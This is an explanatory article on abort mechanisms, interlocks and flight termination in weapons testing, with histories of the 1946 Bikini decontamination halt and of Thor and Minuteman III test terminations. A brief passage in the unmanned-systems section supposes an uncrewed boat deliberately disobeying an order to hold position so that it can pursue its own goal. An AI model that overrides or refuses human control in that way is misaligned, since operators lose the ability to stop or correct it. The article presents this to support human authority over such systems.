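# Abort mechanisms and safety interlocks in weapons testing, and the tests that were stopped to protect people

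## What aborts, interlocks and overrides are, and who may stop a test

Weapons testing means firing, flying, driving or sailing a weapon to find out whether it works and how it fails. Armed forces and manufacturers do most of it on ranges, which are closed areas of land, sea or airspace. Many of the weapons they test can kill the people running the trial, and a prototype may still have undiscovered faults. So engineers build in ways to block a dangerous step or stop the test once something has gone wrong, and armed forces authorize particular people to use them.

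People use the terms interlock, abort and override loosely. An *interlock* is a device or software check that blocks a dangerous action until stated conditions hold. For example, it may keep a gun's firing circuit open until someone has shut the gate to the range. An *abort* ends a test, or one run of it, before its planned end, whether a person or a machine triggers it. A safety officer aborts a run, for example, by halting the countdown after spotting a truck on the range road. An *override* lets a person or a protective system take precedence over whatever is steering the machine, as when an operator disengages a robot vehicle's automatic driver and brakes by hand.

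A *scripted failsafe* is a response that engineers write and review in advance to put a machine in a safer state when a set condition occurs. For example, a target drone might cut its engine after losing its radio link for ten seconds. A *stand-down* is a pause in all of a unit's or programme's activity while someone examines a hazard. If a shell lands outside the range boundary, the commander may order crews to stop firing all guns of that type until inspectors have checked the ammunition.

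One piece of equipment can fit several of these terms. A missile's flight termination system, which ends a flight that has become dangerous, is a means of abort. If it triggers automatically when the missile loses contact with the ground, it is a scripted failsafe too.

### Where these devices rank among safeguards

Aborts, interlocks and overrides are not a safety engineer's first choice. US weapons programmes take their ranking of safety measures from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E. Revision E is still current. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists a lightly amended version from September 2023 as the active text. The Air Force's Arnold test complex still referred to the standard's risk levels in May 2026, in the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*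 (2026).

The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective, and engineers should move down the list only when the better option is not feasible or does not do enough. One hazard that needs such safeguards is a gun turret on trial that could swing round and point at the observers.

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design. Here that might mean a fixed mount that cannot turn at all.
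2. If the hazard has to stay, change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe. A weaker motor would turn the gun slowly enough for people to get clear.
3. Add engineered safeguards, such as a steel stop that blocks the barrel at a certain angle, or an interlock that cuts the firing circuit there.
4. Add warnings. A siren could sound whenever the turret moves.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: a rule about where to stand, and ear defenders for those standing there.

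Interlocks therefore come third. Aborts are harder to place, and the standard does not give them their own rank. An automatic abort looks like an engineered safeguard, since it interrupts the events leading to an accident. An abort that a person must call belongs closer to the bottom of the list, because it depends on somebody noticing a warning, remembering a procedure and acting in time. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, the Department of Defense advises programmes against relying on procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

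The first option is hard to apply to weapons, because they are often meant to be hazardous. Removing the explosive from a shell, for example, would make it safe but useless. The standard allows for this by setting the goal as the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. This wording gives a programme considerable room to settle for an interlock where a redesign would have been safer.

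### The risk matrix and who signs for what remains

An assessor has to grade the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. The standard treats risk as a combination of how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, and sorts severity into four categories. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. An accident is Marginal if somebody misses at least one day of work because of it and Negligible if nobody does, and both categories have lower money thresholds. Environmental damage has its own scale. The assessor then combines severity with likelihood.

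| Likelihood over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to happen often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will happen several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to happen sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely, but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
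| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never happen) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training, warnings and protective equipment are never enough to reach it. A hazard that could kill therefore stays at Medium or above for as long as it exists. The matrix is also coarse because it puts one death, fifty deaths and the loss of a $10 million drone over empty desert in the same column.

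The level of a risk determines who must sign to accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on how the department engineers its weapons, the programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the acquisition executive, the official in charge of buying for an armed service or the whole department. The official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

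For serious and high risks, a second party must formally agree. In a test, that party is a representative of the command or agency responsible for the people in danger, equal in rank to the official who signs. This seems to be the most useful protection in the arrangement for crews and volunteers, since it gives their own superiors a veto. The threshold is still a matter of judgement, because the Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further safeguards.

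### Stopping for seconds, days or months

Those signatures permit a test to begin, but the power to stop one is separate. Who holds that power depends mostly on how long the stop will last.

The decision to end a single run has to be made in seconds, so whoever has the authority must be close to the controls. On a missile or drone range, the range safety officer may end a flight. On a gun range, the operator or a safety officer can call a halt. Automatic devices act without anyone's permission, using limits that someone chose beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises designers to consider giving several operators on a test range the ability to cease fire. Sharing this ability makes sense because a needless abort usually wastes a run, while a failure to abort may kill someone. But a switch that anyone can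 knock by accident is also a hazard. One example in the guide is a kill switch that requires two separate actions in a fixed order, with a layout simple enough for the operator to complete both in time.

A stand-down lasts days, sometimes weeks. The commander of the unit or the head of the test organisation normally orders it, because that person controls the people and the schedule. Investigators use the pause to look for the cause, and for more serious accidents the programme's lead systems engineer must support them with an analysis of the hazards involved. A weapon can need several risk assessments over its life, each for a particular configuration in a particular event, so if a fault changes the risk, the programme may need a new signed assessment as well as a repair before testing resumes.

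Stopping a programme for months is a decision about money and delivery as well as danger. A programme manager can suspend trials, but a long halt usually involves the executive officer, the acquisition executive and eventually a minister or president. These decisions are ordinarily made at formal reviews, since the Department of Defense requires programme reviews and decisions to put a weapon into service to address every serious and high risk. Unlike an operator who stops a run after seeing a truck on the road, the official who can stop a programme reads about the danger, perhaps in a summary that also gives the delivery date.

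### When two safeguards fail together

Safeguards break as well, and the usual remedy is to fit two. Suppose a weapon has two interlocks and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely, the chance that both fail in the same use is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of failures hit both interlocks at once. They might share a power supply or a piece of faulty software, or one technician might have wired both from the same wrong drawing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its rate is

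5/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000.

Separate failures can still coincide, but that adds slightly less than one in a million to the probability and barely changes the total. Both fail about once in 20,000 uses, roughly fifty times as often as the first calculation gave.

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the share for a real pair of interlocks is hard to measure because double failures are rare. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing improvements. Making each interlock ten times more reliable would cut independent double failures a hundredfold, but with the same 5 percent overlap, the chance of both failing would fall only tenfold, to about one in 200,000. A third interlock on the same faulty power supply would add almost no protection. Reducing the overlap from 5 percent to 1 percent, without improving either device, would bring the chance of both failing to about one in 90,000.

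It can also change who decides whether to accept the risk. The Department of Defense generally counts an accident as Improbable when its chance is below one in a million. If the weapon goes through this step once in its life, and a double failure would kill someone, the estimate that assumes independent failures puts the hazard on the border of Improbable, where the risk is Medium and the programme manager can accept it. At one in 20,000, the hazard is Remote, the risk is Serious, and someone a level higher must decide. If the weapon goes through the step a hundred times at that failure rate, the chance of at least one double failure rises to about one in 200.

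### Loss of control and unintended movement

Older safety practice was based on the assumption that someone aboard a weapon might notice trouble and act, but an uncrewed weapon has no one aboard. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) was a first attempt to make up for this. Its contributors drew up thirty safety principles, compared them with more than 115 existing policies and other documents, and found that twelve appeared in no policy. The first of the nine typical accidents they list is unintended or abnormal movement. This includes uncommanded movement, in which a weapon or vehicle moves without an operator's order, usually because of a fault.

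In the 2021 edition, the Department of Defense widened that entry to cover any abnormal operation and listed loss of command and control among the causes. Much of the advice concerns moments when a machine might act without an order. At power-up, its propulsion should be off and its weapons disabled, and people should treat it as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe. Firing should require at least two independent messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever is in control. The abort function should be separate from the AI software and may need its own command path, so that one failure cannot disable both.

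If the radio link or another vital part fails, the machine should move by itself to a safe state chosen beforehand. The guide's glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to people or anything else. Under its main text, however, the risk need only be acceptable in the circumstances, so an armed weapon can be in a safe state while it engages a target. Even a correct response can look alarming. In one of the guide's examples, a steering cable snaps on an uncrewed boat, and the boat goes into its preset safe state, spinning in circles until the fuel runs out. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

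The Department of Defense is firmest on human authority, saying that there should be no circumstance in which the machine overrides human control or refuses a request to hand control back. It reasons that an autonomous system's goals may diverge from those of its operators, and that nobody knows whether a fully autonomous system can be designed to prevent this. But it calls for the abilities to take over and to abort only where "appropriate and feasible", and the whole document is guidance from which a programme may depart if it records its reasons.

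If an uncrewed boat turns for the shore after an operator orders it to hold its position, it may be following a rule, such as a return that engineers scripted months earlier for when it loses its link. It may be broken, for example with a jammed rudder. Or it may be deliberately disobeying, meaning that its software recognised the order and acted against it because holding still would have prevented it from achieving a goal it was pursuing. These look identical to someone watching from the jetty, who doesn't have the records and tests needed to tell them apart.

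## Bikini, 1946: atomic tests ended after the ships became too radioactive to work on

In July 1946, the United States held a series of atomic tests called Operation Crossroads at Bikini Atoll, a ring of small Pacific islands around a lagoon. The Navy wanted to learn what an atomic bomb would do to warships. A joint Army and Navy task force of about 42,000 people, led by Admiral William Blandy, anchored or beached more than 90 surplus and captured vessels there as targets. The United States planned three explosions, called Able, Baker and Charlie, but carried out only the first two.

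In the Able test on 1 July, a bomb dropped from a bomber burst in the air well off its aiming point. It sank five ships but left little lasting radioactivity on the others. For the Baker test on 25 July, the task force hung the bomb 90 feet (27 metres) under a landing ship. The explosion threw up about a million tons of water in a column more than a mile high, which fell back over the fleet as radioactive spray and mist. Eight ships sank or capsized. Most of the others stayed afloat, but radioactive material had lodged in their paint, rust, rope and canvas.

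Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had warned of this in autumn 1945. They expected about half of the radioactive products of an underwater burst to stay in the nearby water, and the spray to contaminate a large area. Their warning is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), whose commentary relies heavily on Jonathan Weisgall's 1994 book *Operation Crossroads*. Despite the warning, the task force had no plan for cleaning the ships.

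Crews had to improvise ways to decontaminate the ships. Fireboats hosed the destroyer *Hughes* with seawater, which halved the radiation the first time but had no effect the second time. Experimenters blasted pieces of contaminated equipment with ground corncobs, coconut shells, rice and coffee. Only removing the surface worked well, either with sand or with a lye solution that stripped the paint. At the end of July the officer in charge of the target ships ordered their crews, 8,463 men in all, to start scrubbing, though only some of them seem to have worked on contaminated ships.

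### A daily limit and the monitors who enforced it

The men's protection rested on a *tolerance dose*, the amount of radiation that specialists then thought a worker could take every day without lasting harm. The task force set it at 0.1 roentgen. A roentgen is a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, which are penetrating enough to reach a man through his clothes. The procedure went roughly like this:

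1. Fireboats sprayed a ship until men could stay aboard for at least two hours within the limit.
2. A radiation monitor, a person trained to use a Geiger counter, measured the decks and worked out how long each party could stay.
3. The crew scrubbed in relays. The monitor stayed with them and could order them off when their time was up.
4. Some of the men wore film badges, pieces of photographic film that darken with exposure to radiation. Technicians developed the film afterwards and estimated each wearer's dose.
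5. After work the men showered and changed, and their clothes went to the laundry.

The time limit in step 2 comes from a short sum. Suppose a deck gives a reading of 1.2 roentgens a day. Dividing by 24 gives the hourly rate:

1.2 ÷ 24 = 0.05 roentgen an hour.

A man therefore reaches the daily limit after

0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 hours.

The two-hour threshold for sending a crew aboard is equivalent to a reading of 1.2 roentgens a day. Important ships still gave readings of 1 to 10 roentgens a day after repeated washing, and at 10 a crew could work for only about 14 minutes before reaching the dose limit. Armies similarly limit a crew's hours in a noisy, shaking vehicle.

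This calculation assumes that the man had no other exposure that day, but at Bikini he usually did, because the support ships where the men slept took in contaminated lagoon water and had radioactive weed growing on their hulls. Living in the lagoon could use up a tenth of the daily limit, which would cut the two hours to 1 hour 48 minutes. On one support ship, the *Sumner*, radiation at the bunks nearest the hull was 0.156 roentgen a day on 28 July, so eight hours' sleep there used up half the limit.

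### Why the safeguard failed

Film badges showed a person's dose only after the film was developed, so the radiation monitors were the only real means of stopping work in time, and there were too few of them. On the cruiser *Salt Lake City*, four of the six monitors and twenty other people in the working parties exceeded the daily limit between 3 and 7 August. There was about one monitor for every sixteen workers, and the chairman of the task force's medico-legal board wanted one for every ten. But 350 monitors and other safety staff were due to leave on 15 August, which would have left about two dozen servicemen and a few civilians to cover more than 70 ships. Badges were also scarce, and only about 15 percent of the participants in the operation ever received one.

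Some officers also resisted the monitors. Colonel Stafford Warren, the Army doctor who advised Blandy on radiation safety, complained of their "hairy-chested approach" to a danger they could not see, according to IEER, an American research group critical of nuclear weapons programmes. Monitors on the captured German cruiser *Prinz Eugen* thought that its officers were indifferent to the limit, and suspected that men had slept aboard. The ship's log does not support that charge, and its commanding officer's report suggests that he took the precautions seriously. In many cases, officers may simply not have understood the danger. They knew how to judge whether a deck was clean but, according to the National Security Archive, did not grasp that a spotless one could still be dangerous.

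Plutonium was harder to guard against. Much of the plutonium in a bomb does not split when it explodes, and Baker had scattered it over the fleet. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but can do serious harm if the plutonium gets inside the body. A man could take it in by breathing dust or eating with dirty hands. Neither the Geiger counters nor the film badges used at Bikini could detect alpha particles. This was a common-cause failure, because even a man who wore a badge and was accompanied by a monitor, both safeguards against gamma rays, had no protection from plutonium.

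Scrubbing made the gamma reading a less reliable guide to how much plutonium remained. A Los Alamos laboratory on nearby Kwajalein Atoll had worked out how many alpha particles to expect for a given gamma reading. For a platform on the battleship *New York* that gave 3 roentgens a day, the expected figure was 13.5 counts a minute from each square centimetre, but the sample gave 25. The chemists' explanation was that washing had removed other radioactive material more easily than plutonium. Natural decay had a similar effect, because the gamma emitters faded within weeks or months while the amount of plutonium hardly changed. A crew that saw the gamma reading fall could therefore decide to stay longer, even though nearly as much plutonium remained.

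### How Warren got the scrubbing stopped

Soon after Baker, Warren wrote to his wife that the work was going slowly but should be finished by 14 August. On 3 August, however, he warned Blandy that the fleet had about 100 acres of contaminated deck and superstructure, and that no practical method short of removing the surface would clean wood or rust. Most of the men were young, and he also feared that even doses within the limit might, over a long period, cause sterility, anaemia and genetic damage.

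By 7 August he wanted the work to end on the 15th. He told Blandy that few of his instruments were still reliable, and that the radioactivity was too patchy for anyone to estimate an individual's dose. He did not expect untrained sailors to follow the precautions consistently. He wrote that quick decontamination was impossible "without exposing personnel seriously to radiation".

Blandy gave way in stages. On 8 August he asked Washington for permission to take 39 target ships out of service, because he could not make them all safe to board for long enough, but he still wanted ten ships cleaned for Charlie. In his *Memo to Brigadier General Nichols* (1946), Colonel Betts, a Manhattan Project observer, reported that by 9 August Warren had brought in stricter badge rules and demanded more monitors and a ship where workers could shower. All this had slowed the work, but Blandy insisted on continuing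 "no matter how long it may take".

The next day he called a conference and stopped it. News of plutonium inside the *Prinz Eugen* had apparently changed his mind. On 9 August officers had taken samples from its wardroom, where the counters showed so little radiation that men could stay for eight hours. According to the task force's own account, analysis of these samples revealed alpha emitters. The timing makes this doubtful, since the *New York* samples had taken three days to collect, analyse and report. More likely, Warren's staff found ordinary radioactive dust in living quarters they had expected to be clean, and inferred the plutonium from the laboratory's ratio.

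Later tests supported Warren's inference. Chemists found alpha emitters in all 31 samples they tested from 23 target ships, mostly at low levels. Warren had only indirect evidence on 10 August, but waiting for laboratory results would have left men exposed to the dust. The National Security Archive notes that later studies suggest he overestimated the danger, though he had to judge it with the instruments of 1946.

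The halt was never complete. Men could still go aboard to recover instruments, make short surveys, do salvage work and prepare ships for towing, and limited cleaning resumed on 13 August for that purpose. From 14 August everyone who boarded was supposed to wear a badge, but some did not. When somebody proposed running the ships' engines to pump them out and inspect them, Warren refused in a stern memorandum. Tugs began towing the fleet to Kwajalein on 19 August.

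Warren had no formal power to end the operation and could only advise Blandy, who was also responsible for getting the ships ready for the next explosion. The sailors also had no representative with a veto. Current American rules require one for serious and high risks.

### Why Charlie never took place

Charlie was a deep-water explosion planned for the spring of 1947. Popular accounts often say that the government cancelled it because the Navy could not clean the target ships. This is partly true, because the halt interrupted work on the five large warships and five submarines chosen for Charlie, which were due in Pearl Harbor by 15 January.

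The papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946), the heads of the armed services, point to other reasons for cancelling Charlie. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the Chiefs to cancel it on 7 August, three days before the scrubbing stopped. He argued that Able and Baker had already answered the main military questions, and that a deep explosion would probably sink no more than one major ship. Los Alamos could not spare people to assemble the bomb in 1947 or 1948 without delaying its research. The country had only a few bombs, and Groves thought even one could matter a great deal in an emergency.

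Blandy objected on 17 August. He replied that the purpose had always been to find out how much damage a bomb did at various distances, not whether it could sink a ship. He thought it unsound that only a few civilian scientists could assemble such an important weapon, and said naval officers could learn to take charge of the work within six months. He also argued that the contamination was a reason to hold Charlie, because a deep explosion would probably throw up another column of contaminated water and only a test could show how dangerous it was. He worried too that the public might accuse the Navy of dodging the most decisive test.

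The Joint Chiefs sided with Groves on 23 August and recommended postponing Charlie indefinitely. They cited the delay to Los Alamos, the president's recent economy measures, the state of the world and the results already in hand. They did not mention crew safety in the proposed press release, which called the operation "an unqualified success", or in their secret advice to the secretaries of war and the navy, where they had less reason to leave it out. Blandy, who knew the state of the ships better than anyone in Washington, was still arguing for Charlie a week after he had stopped the scrubbing.

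Concern for the crews therefore explains the halt in August, but probably very little of Charlie's cancellation. The contaminated ships would have made the test slower and more expensive, which can only have helped Groves's case. The Navy eventually exploded a bomb in deep water off Mexico in 1955.

### Doses and deaths

Few men had worn badges, so later researchers had to reconstruct most doses from the readings taken on each ship. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Analysis of Radiation Exposure for Naval Units of Operation Crossroads* (1982) is one such reconstruction and has a separate volume on the target ships.

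In *Operation Crossroads* (1985), GAO, Congress's auditor, objected that the agency's estimates did not allow for errors in the badges and film processing, or for men who had washed badly after work. The agency had also failed to measure what people breathed in, swallowed or absorbed through open wounds. A few weeks earlier, Phillips, Klemm and Goetz (1985) had tried to calculate these internal doses for the agency in *Internal Dose Assessment*, but calculations could not fully make up for the measurements missing from 1946. GAO pointed out that the errors mattered because the Veterans Administration used the estimates to decide claims for radiation-related disability. Few veterans won their claims until 1988, when Congress removed the need to prove exposure.

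A document quoted in IEER's *Irradiation of Personnel During Operation Crossroads* describes Groves as "very much afraid" that men from the tests would bring such claims. IEER judged the operation's radiation safety grossly negligent. That seems fair whatever the doses were, given the missing badges and the lack of any plan for cleaning the ships.

The effect on the men's lifespans appears to have been small. The Institute of Medicine's *Mortality of Veteran Participants in the CROSSROADS Nuclear Test* (1996) compared deaths among participants and similar servicemen who had not been there. The participants' death rate was slightly higher, equivalent to losing about three months of life on average. Deaths from cancer and leukaemia, where harm from radiation should be easiest to see, were not significantly more common. Something other than radiation, in the men or their service, may therefore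 explain the difference. However, a comparison of whole groups could miss harm to the few who had breathed in the most plutonium.

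## Missiles destroyed or shut down in tests, from 1962 to the Minuteman III

People who test missiles may have only seconds to stop one that turns the wrong way, because it can threaten a town or a ship before anyone has worked out what is wrong with it. American ranges can therefore require a missile to carry a flight termination system, which breaks it up or cuts its thrust. The Range Commanders Council, which brings together the commanders of the main US test ranges, sets out the rules for this equipment in its *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319.

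### How a flight termination system works

When an officer ends a flight from the ground, the system works like this:

1. **Tracking.** Radars follow the missile, and navigation sensors aboard may report its position too. The missile also radios back data on the condition of its termination system.
2. **Predicted impact point.** A computer on the ground continually works out where the missile would land if its thrust stopped at that instant.
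3. **Destruct lines.** Before the test, safety analysts draw boundaries on the map. They place them far enough from towns and other protected areas that a missile destroyed at the line will drop its wreckage short of them.
4. **The officer's decision.** The range safety officer, whose title at the big launch ranges is mission flight control officer, watches the impact point. If it is about to cross a line, the officer ends the flight without needing to know why the missile has strayed.
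5. **Coded radio command.** The officer's console transmits an arming signal and then a termination signal, so one stray signal cannot destroy the missile.
6. **Receiver.** Two receivers aboard, each with its own battery and wiring, decode the signals.
7. **Safe-and-arm device.** A mechanical barrier or a break in the firing circuit stops the charge from going off while people are working near the missile. The range normally arms the device shortly before launch, ahead of the circuits that ignite the engine.
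8. **Explosive charge or thrust cut-off.** Nobody can switch off a solid-fuel motor once it is burning, so a charge splits its casing and the pressure that drives it escapes. On a liquid-fuel missile, a charge can cut open the tanks, or valves can shut off the fuel.

The officer has little time because the impact point moves over the ground much faster than the missile does. Suppose a missile at height h is climbing at speed v and moving sideways at speed u. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it would land at a distance of

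u × (v + √(v² + 2gh)) ÷ g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A missile 10 kilometres up, climbing at 500 metres a second and moving sideways at 200, would land 23.8 kilometres further on. If the engine adds 10 metres a second to both speeds over the next second, the missile moves about 200 metres sideways, but its predicted impact point moves nearly 2 kilometres.

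Termination has to be irrevocable, and it must not make the propellant detonate. If the vehicle has a crew, the range builds in a delay between shutting down the engine and firing the charge so that the crew can escape. A target drone, the kind of aircraft that hit the USS *Chancellorsville* in 2013, can be terminated by moving its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide.

The Range Commanders Council also separates the people who control the system from those who want the test to succeed. Range safety staff operate the consoles, and a missile's developers may not activate the system without their approval. The range commander has the final say on safety. At Bikini, by contrast, Admiral Blandy had been responsible for both keeping the men safe and carrying out the next explosion.

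The radio link can fail, so many systems include a scripted failsafe that ends the flight if a receiver gets no valid signal for a set time, which engineers choose to suit the missile's performance. This creates a danger that one faulty receiver will destroy a healthy missile. Engineers can reduce that danger by connecting the two receivers. While one still has a good signal, it sends the other a message that blocks the failsafe, so the failsafe ends the flight only if both receivers lose the link. The failsafe must never block the officer's own command.

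### Reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence

The council requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. This means that the system is predicted to work at least 999 times in 1,000, and that a less reliable system would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing results this good.

Engineers could try to prove this by testing alone. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. They would need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

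0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,740. At four launches a year, 2,995 trials would take almost 750 years, and each trial would require destroying a missile.

Nobody does this. Instead, the council counts the requirement as met when a system complies with the rest of the standard, which runs to hundreds of pages. Manufacturers test samples of each part under more vibration, shock and heat than they expect in flight, then give every unit they deliver a milder test. They can't test an explosive part and then use it, so they fire samples from each batch. Before launch, crews check the whole installed system, using a simulator in place of the device that sets off the charge.

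The two separate sets of equipment, which engineers call strings, also help. Suppose each string fails 3 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both strings fail 9 times in 10,000, and the system's reliability is 0.9991. But if 5 percent of failures hit both strings at once, those shared failures alone come to 15 in 10,000, more than the 10 that the standard allows. The council therefore asks designers to use separate batteries, cables and connectors, to mount the strings as far apart as possible and, where they can, to point them in different directions so that one blow is less likely to break both.

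The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction based on design rules and tests of parts. It relies on the engineers' judgement that they have not overlooked a weakness common to both strings.

### Thor missiles with nuclear warheads, 1962

In 1962 the United States launched nuclear warheads from Johnston Island, about 1,445 kilometres west-southwest of Honolulu, to study high-altitude nuclear explosions as a defence against ballistic missiles. *Operation Dominic I*, an official history by Berkhouse, Davis and colleagues (1983), lists five successful explosions in this series, which was called Operation Fishbowl. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* reports that range safety officers also destroyed four liquid-fuel Thor missiles carrying warheads.

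Bluegill, the first of the four, took off in June, and the radar lost it. Ships were in the area, and officers destroyed the missile because they could not be sure its path was safe, according to the Super Sabre Society, an association of former fighter pilots. In a film about the tests, the joint task force that ran them acknowledged that one missile destroyed as off course had been on the correct trajectory (JTF-8, 1962). This was almost certainly Bluegill. The decision still looks right, because without a track the officers had no impact point to compare with the destruct lines, and waiting could have meant dropping a nuclear warhead near a ship.

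Starfish took off late on 19 June. Its engine failed about a minute into the flight, and the range safety officer destroyed it. This kept the missile from going anywhere else, although the people on the launch island were directly underneath it. There was no nuclear explosion, but wreckage fell around the launch site, and searchers found plutonium from the warhead on neighbouring Sand Island. A radiological study quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Cleaning up Johnston Atoll* concluded that the wind had probably carried some of the plutonium away as dust, and that more had probably fallen into the sea.

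The worst accident came on 25 July, during Bluegill Prime, the second attempt at Bluegill. The engine ignited, but a fuel valve stuck, and the missile burned on its pad. Officials destroyed it by remote control before it could lift off. The warhead's high explosive detonated and scattered plutonium around the launch complex, but again there was no nuclear explosion.

The command removed the danger that the crippled missile would leave the pad with a live nuclear warhead and come down somewhere unpredictable, but it left contamination on an island where people had to work. It is unclear how much of that contamination the command caused, because a fuel fire might have set off the explosive anyway. The officer had only seconds to choose, and local contamination was clearly the lesser harm. The decision protected people at a distance, but the crews who went back to the pad were exposed to a new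 hazard.

Workers took several weeks to decontaminate and rebuild the launch complex, and the next successful Fishbowl explosion did not come until 19 October. Berkhouse and colleagues report that supervisors enforced strict safety measures during the cleanup and that nobody was significantly contaminated. The task force gave a film badge to everybody stationed on Johnston Island in 1962, an improvement on Bikini, where most men never received one.

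But the badges could not detect plutonium, so the statement about the cleanup crews must rest on other checks. The badges were also not very good at measuring the radiation they were designed to detect. When researchers re-examined 1,349 of them in 1979 and 1980, they found that 45 percent had some damage from light, heat or age, which usually made the recorded dose too high.

The third attempt at Bluegill veered out of control in October, and officers destroyed that missile too. The fourth succeeded on 25 October.

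### Three Minuteman III tests

The Minuteman III is a solid-fuel intercontinental missile that normally stands in a silo with a nuclear warhead. The Air Force regularly launches unarmed ones from Vandenberg in California towards the Marshall Islands to check that they still work. Three of these tests ended early. The missile's own computer stopped one, and officers on the ground stopped the other two.

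On 5 May 2021, a Minuteman III's computer detected a fault in the sequence of steps during the countdown and shut itself down, so the missile did not leave its silo.

The other two missiles were stopped in flight. On 31 July 2018, mission flight control officers ordered one to self-destruct over the Pacific, according to Molenda's *Minuteman III Flight Test Terminated After Anomaly Detected*. At 12:06 a.m. on 1 November 2023, Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit that runs the range, ended the other's flight over the ocean. A South Korean delegation was there to observe the launch, according to The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch*.

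In the 2021 shutdown, an interlock stopped a launch that the crew had ordered. The missile's onboard computer checked each step and, following a rule set by its designers, let the launch continue only if the checks succeeded. It needed no information about where the missile might land. A false alarm would only have postponed the test, and engineers could examine the whole missile in its silo afterwards.

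The officers in 2018 and 2023 worked from outside the missile and had no such safe default. A missile in its silo stays there if nobody acts, but a missile in flight keeps going, so somebody has to stop it, usually before anyone can explain the fault. Destroying the missile also destroys much of the evidence about what went wrong. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles, described the 2023 trigger only as an anomaly, meaning any unexpected event, in its announcement *Minuteman III test provides vital data before termination*. It added that anomalies can come from the test equipment as well as from the missile. The command was setting up a group to look for the cause, with members from the missile's test squadron and the range's safety office.

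A needless termination in flight is therefore much more expensive than a needless shutdown in the silo, but the officer still has to accept some needless terminations. Nobody would have been hurt if the 2021 shutdown had been unnecessary, or if the missiles destroyed in 2018 and 2023 had been on course, as Bluegill was.

### Flight termination by an onboard computer

In an autonomous flight termination system, a computer aboard the missile or rocket decides whether to end the flight, instead of the officer. Safety analysts still draw the boundaries before the flight, then turn them into a table of rules for the computer to apply. A simple rule might end the flight if, after lift-off, the predicted impact point stays beyond a set line for half a second. Many rockets can use the same general software, but each mission has its own table. A digital signature helps show whether anyone has altered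 the table since the range approved it.

During flight, the computer continually reads the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's own motion. Each time, it combines the readings into one estimate and checks it against the rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, the computer sends a firing signal along two separate paths.

The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in the data longer than three seconds. The computer must also end the flight if the rocket behaves erratically or starts to break up. Designers can add a separate circuit that ends the flight if the main processors stop working. This resembles runtime assurance, the simple monitoring software that test teams use on aircraft flown by AI, but runtime assurance normally tries to save the aircraft.

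Engineers first run simulated flights to check that the software ends the bad ones and no others. They then feed the real unit artificial sensor readings and deliberately introduce faults. Finally, they test the complete system as it will fly. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, an online library for companies that launch there, includes test cases for checking each mission's rules and compares the capabilities and known deficiencies of different versions of the standard software.

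Some companies have also flown the new system alongside the old one. Rocket Lab did so on four flights of its Electron rocket before relying on the autonomous system alone in December 2019. NASA had flown its first test unit on a small research rocket in April 2006, so the technology took well over a decade to become routine.

In a memo reported by Defense Daily, General John Raymond, then head of the US Space Force, required everyone launching into space from Cape Canaveral or Vandenberg to change over by 1 October 2025. His reasons were resilience, lower costs and the capacity for more launches. Existing test programmes may use the ground-commanded system until 1 October 2030. After that, any programme that still needs one must provide its own. Spaceport planning guidance from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, also ends the ground service with the 2030 fiscal year.

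The changeover to autonomous systems is far advanced in space launch but has hardly begun in weapons testing. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) reports that these systems are standard on NASA and Space Force launches but have not yet moved into the other services. Even in space launch, the changeover seems incomplete. NASA's Space Launch System rocket is due to have an autonomous system by its Artemis III mission, which had not flown by late 2026.

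### Arguments for and against removing the officer

The main argument for autonomy in missile testing is distance. A ground station needs an unobstructed path to the missile, and on some flights the horizon blocks it after 40 to 60 kilometres. Agte and colleagues find problems with each alternative. Signals bounced off the upper atmosphere vary with the time of day and solar activity. Relay aircraft need crews and fuel. A high-orbit satellite adds a round-trip delay of at least 0.24 seconds, before any processing. In the example above, the impact point would move almost half a kilometre in that time.

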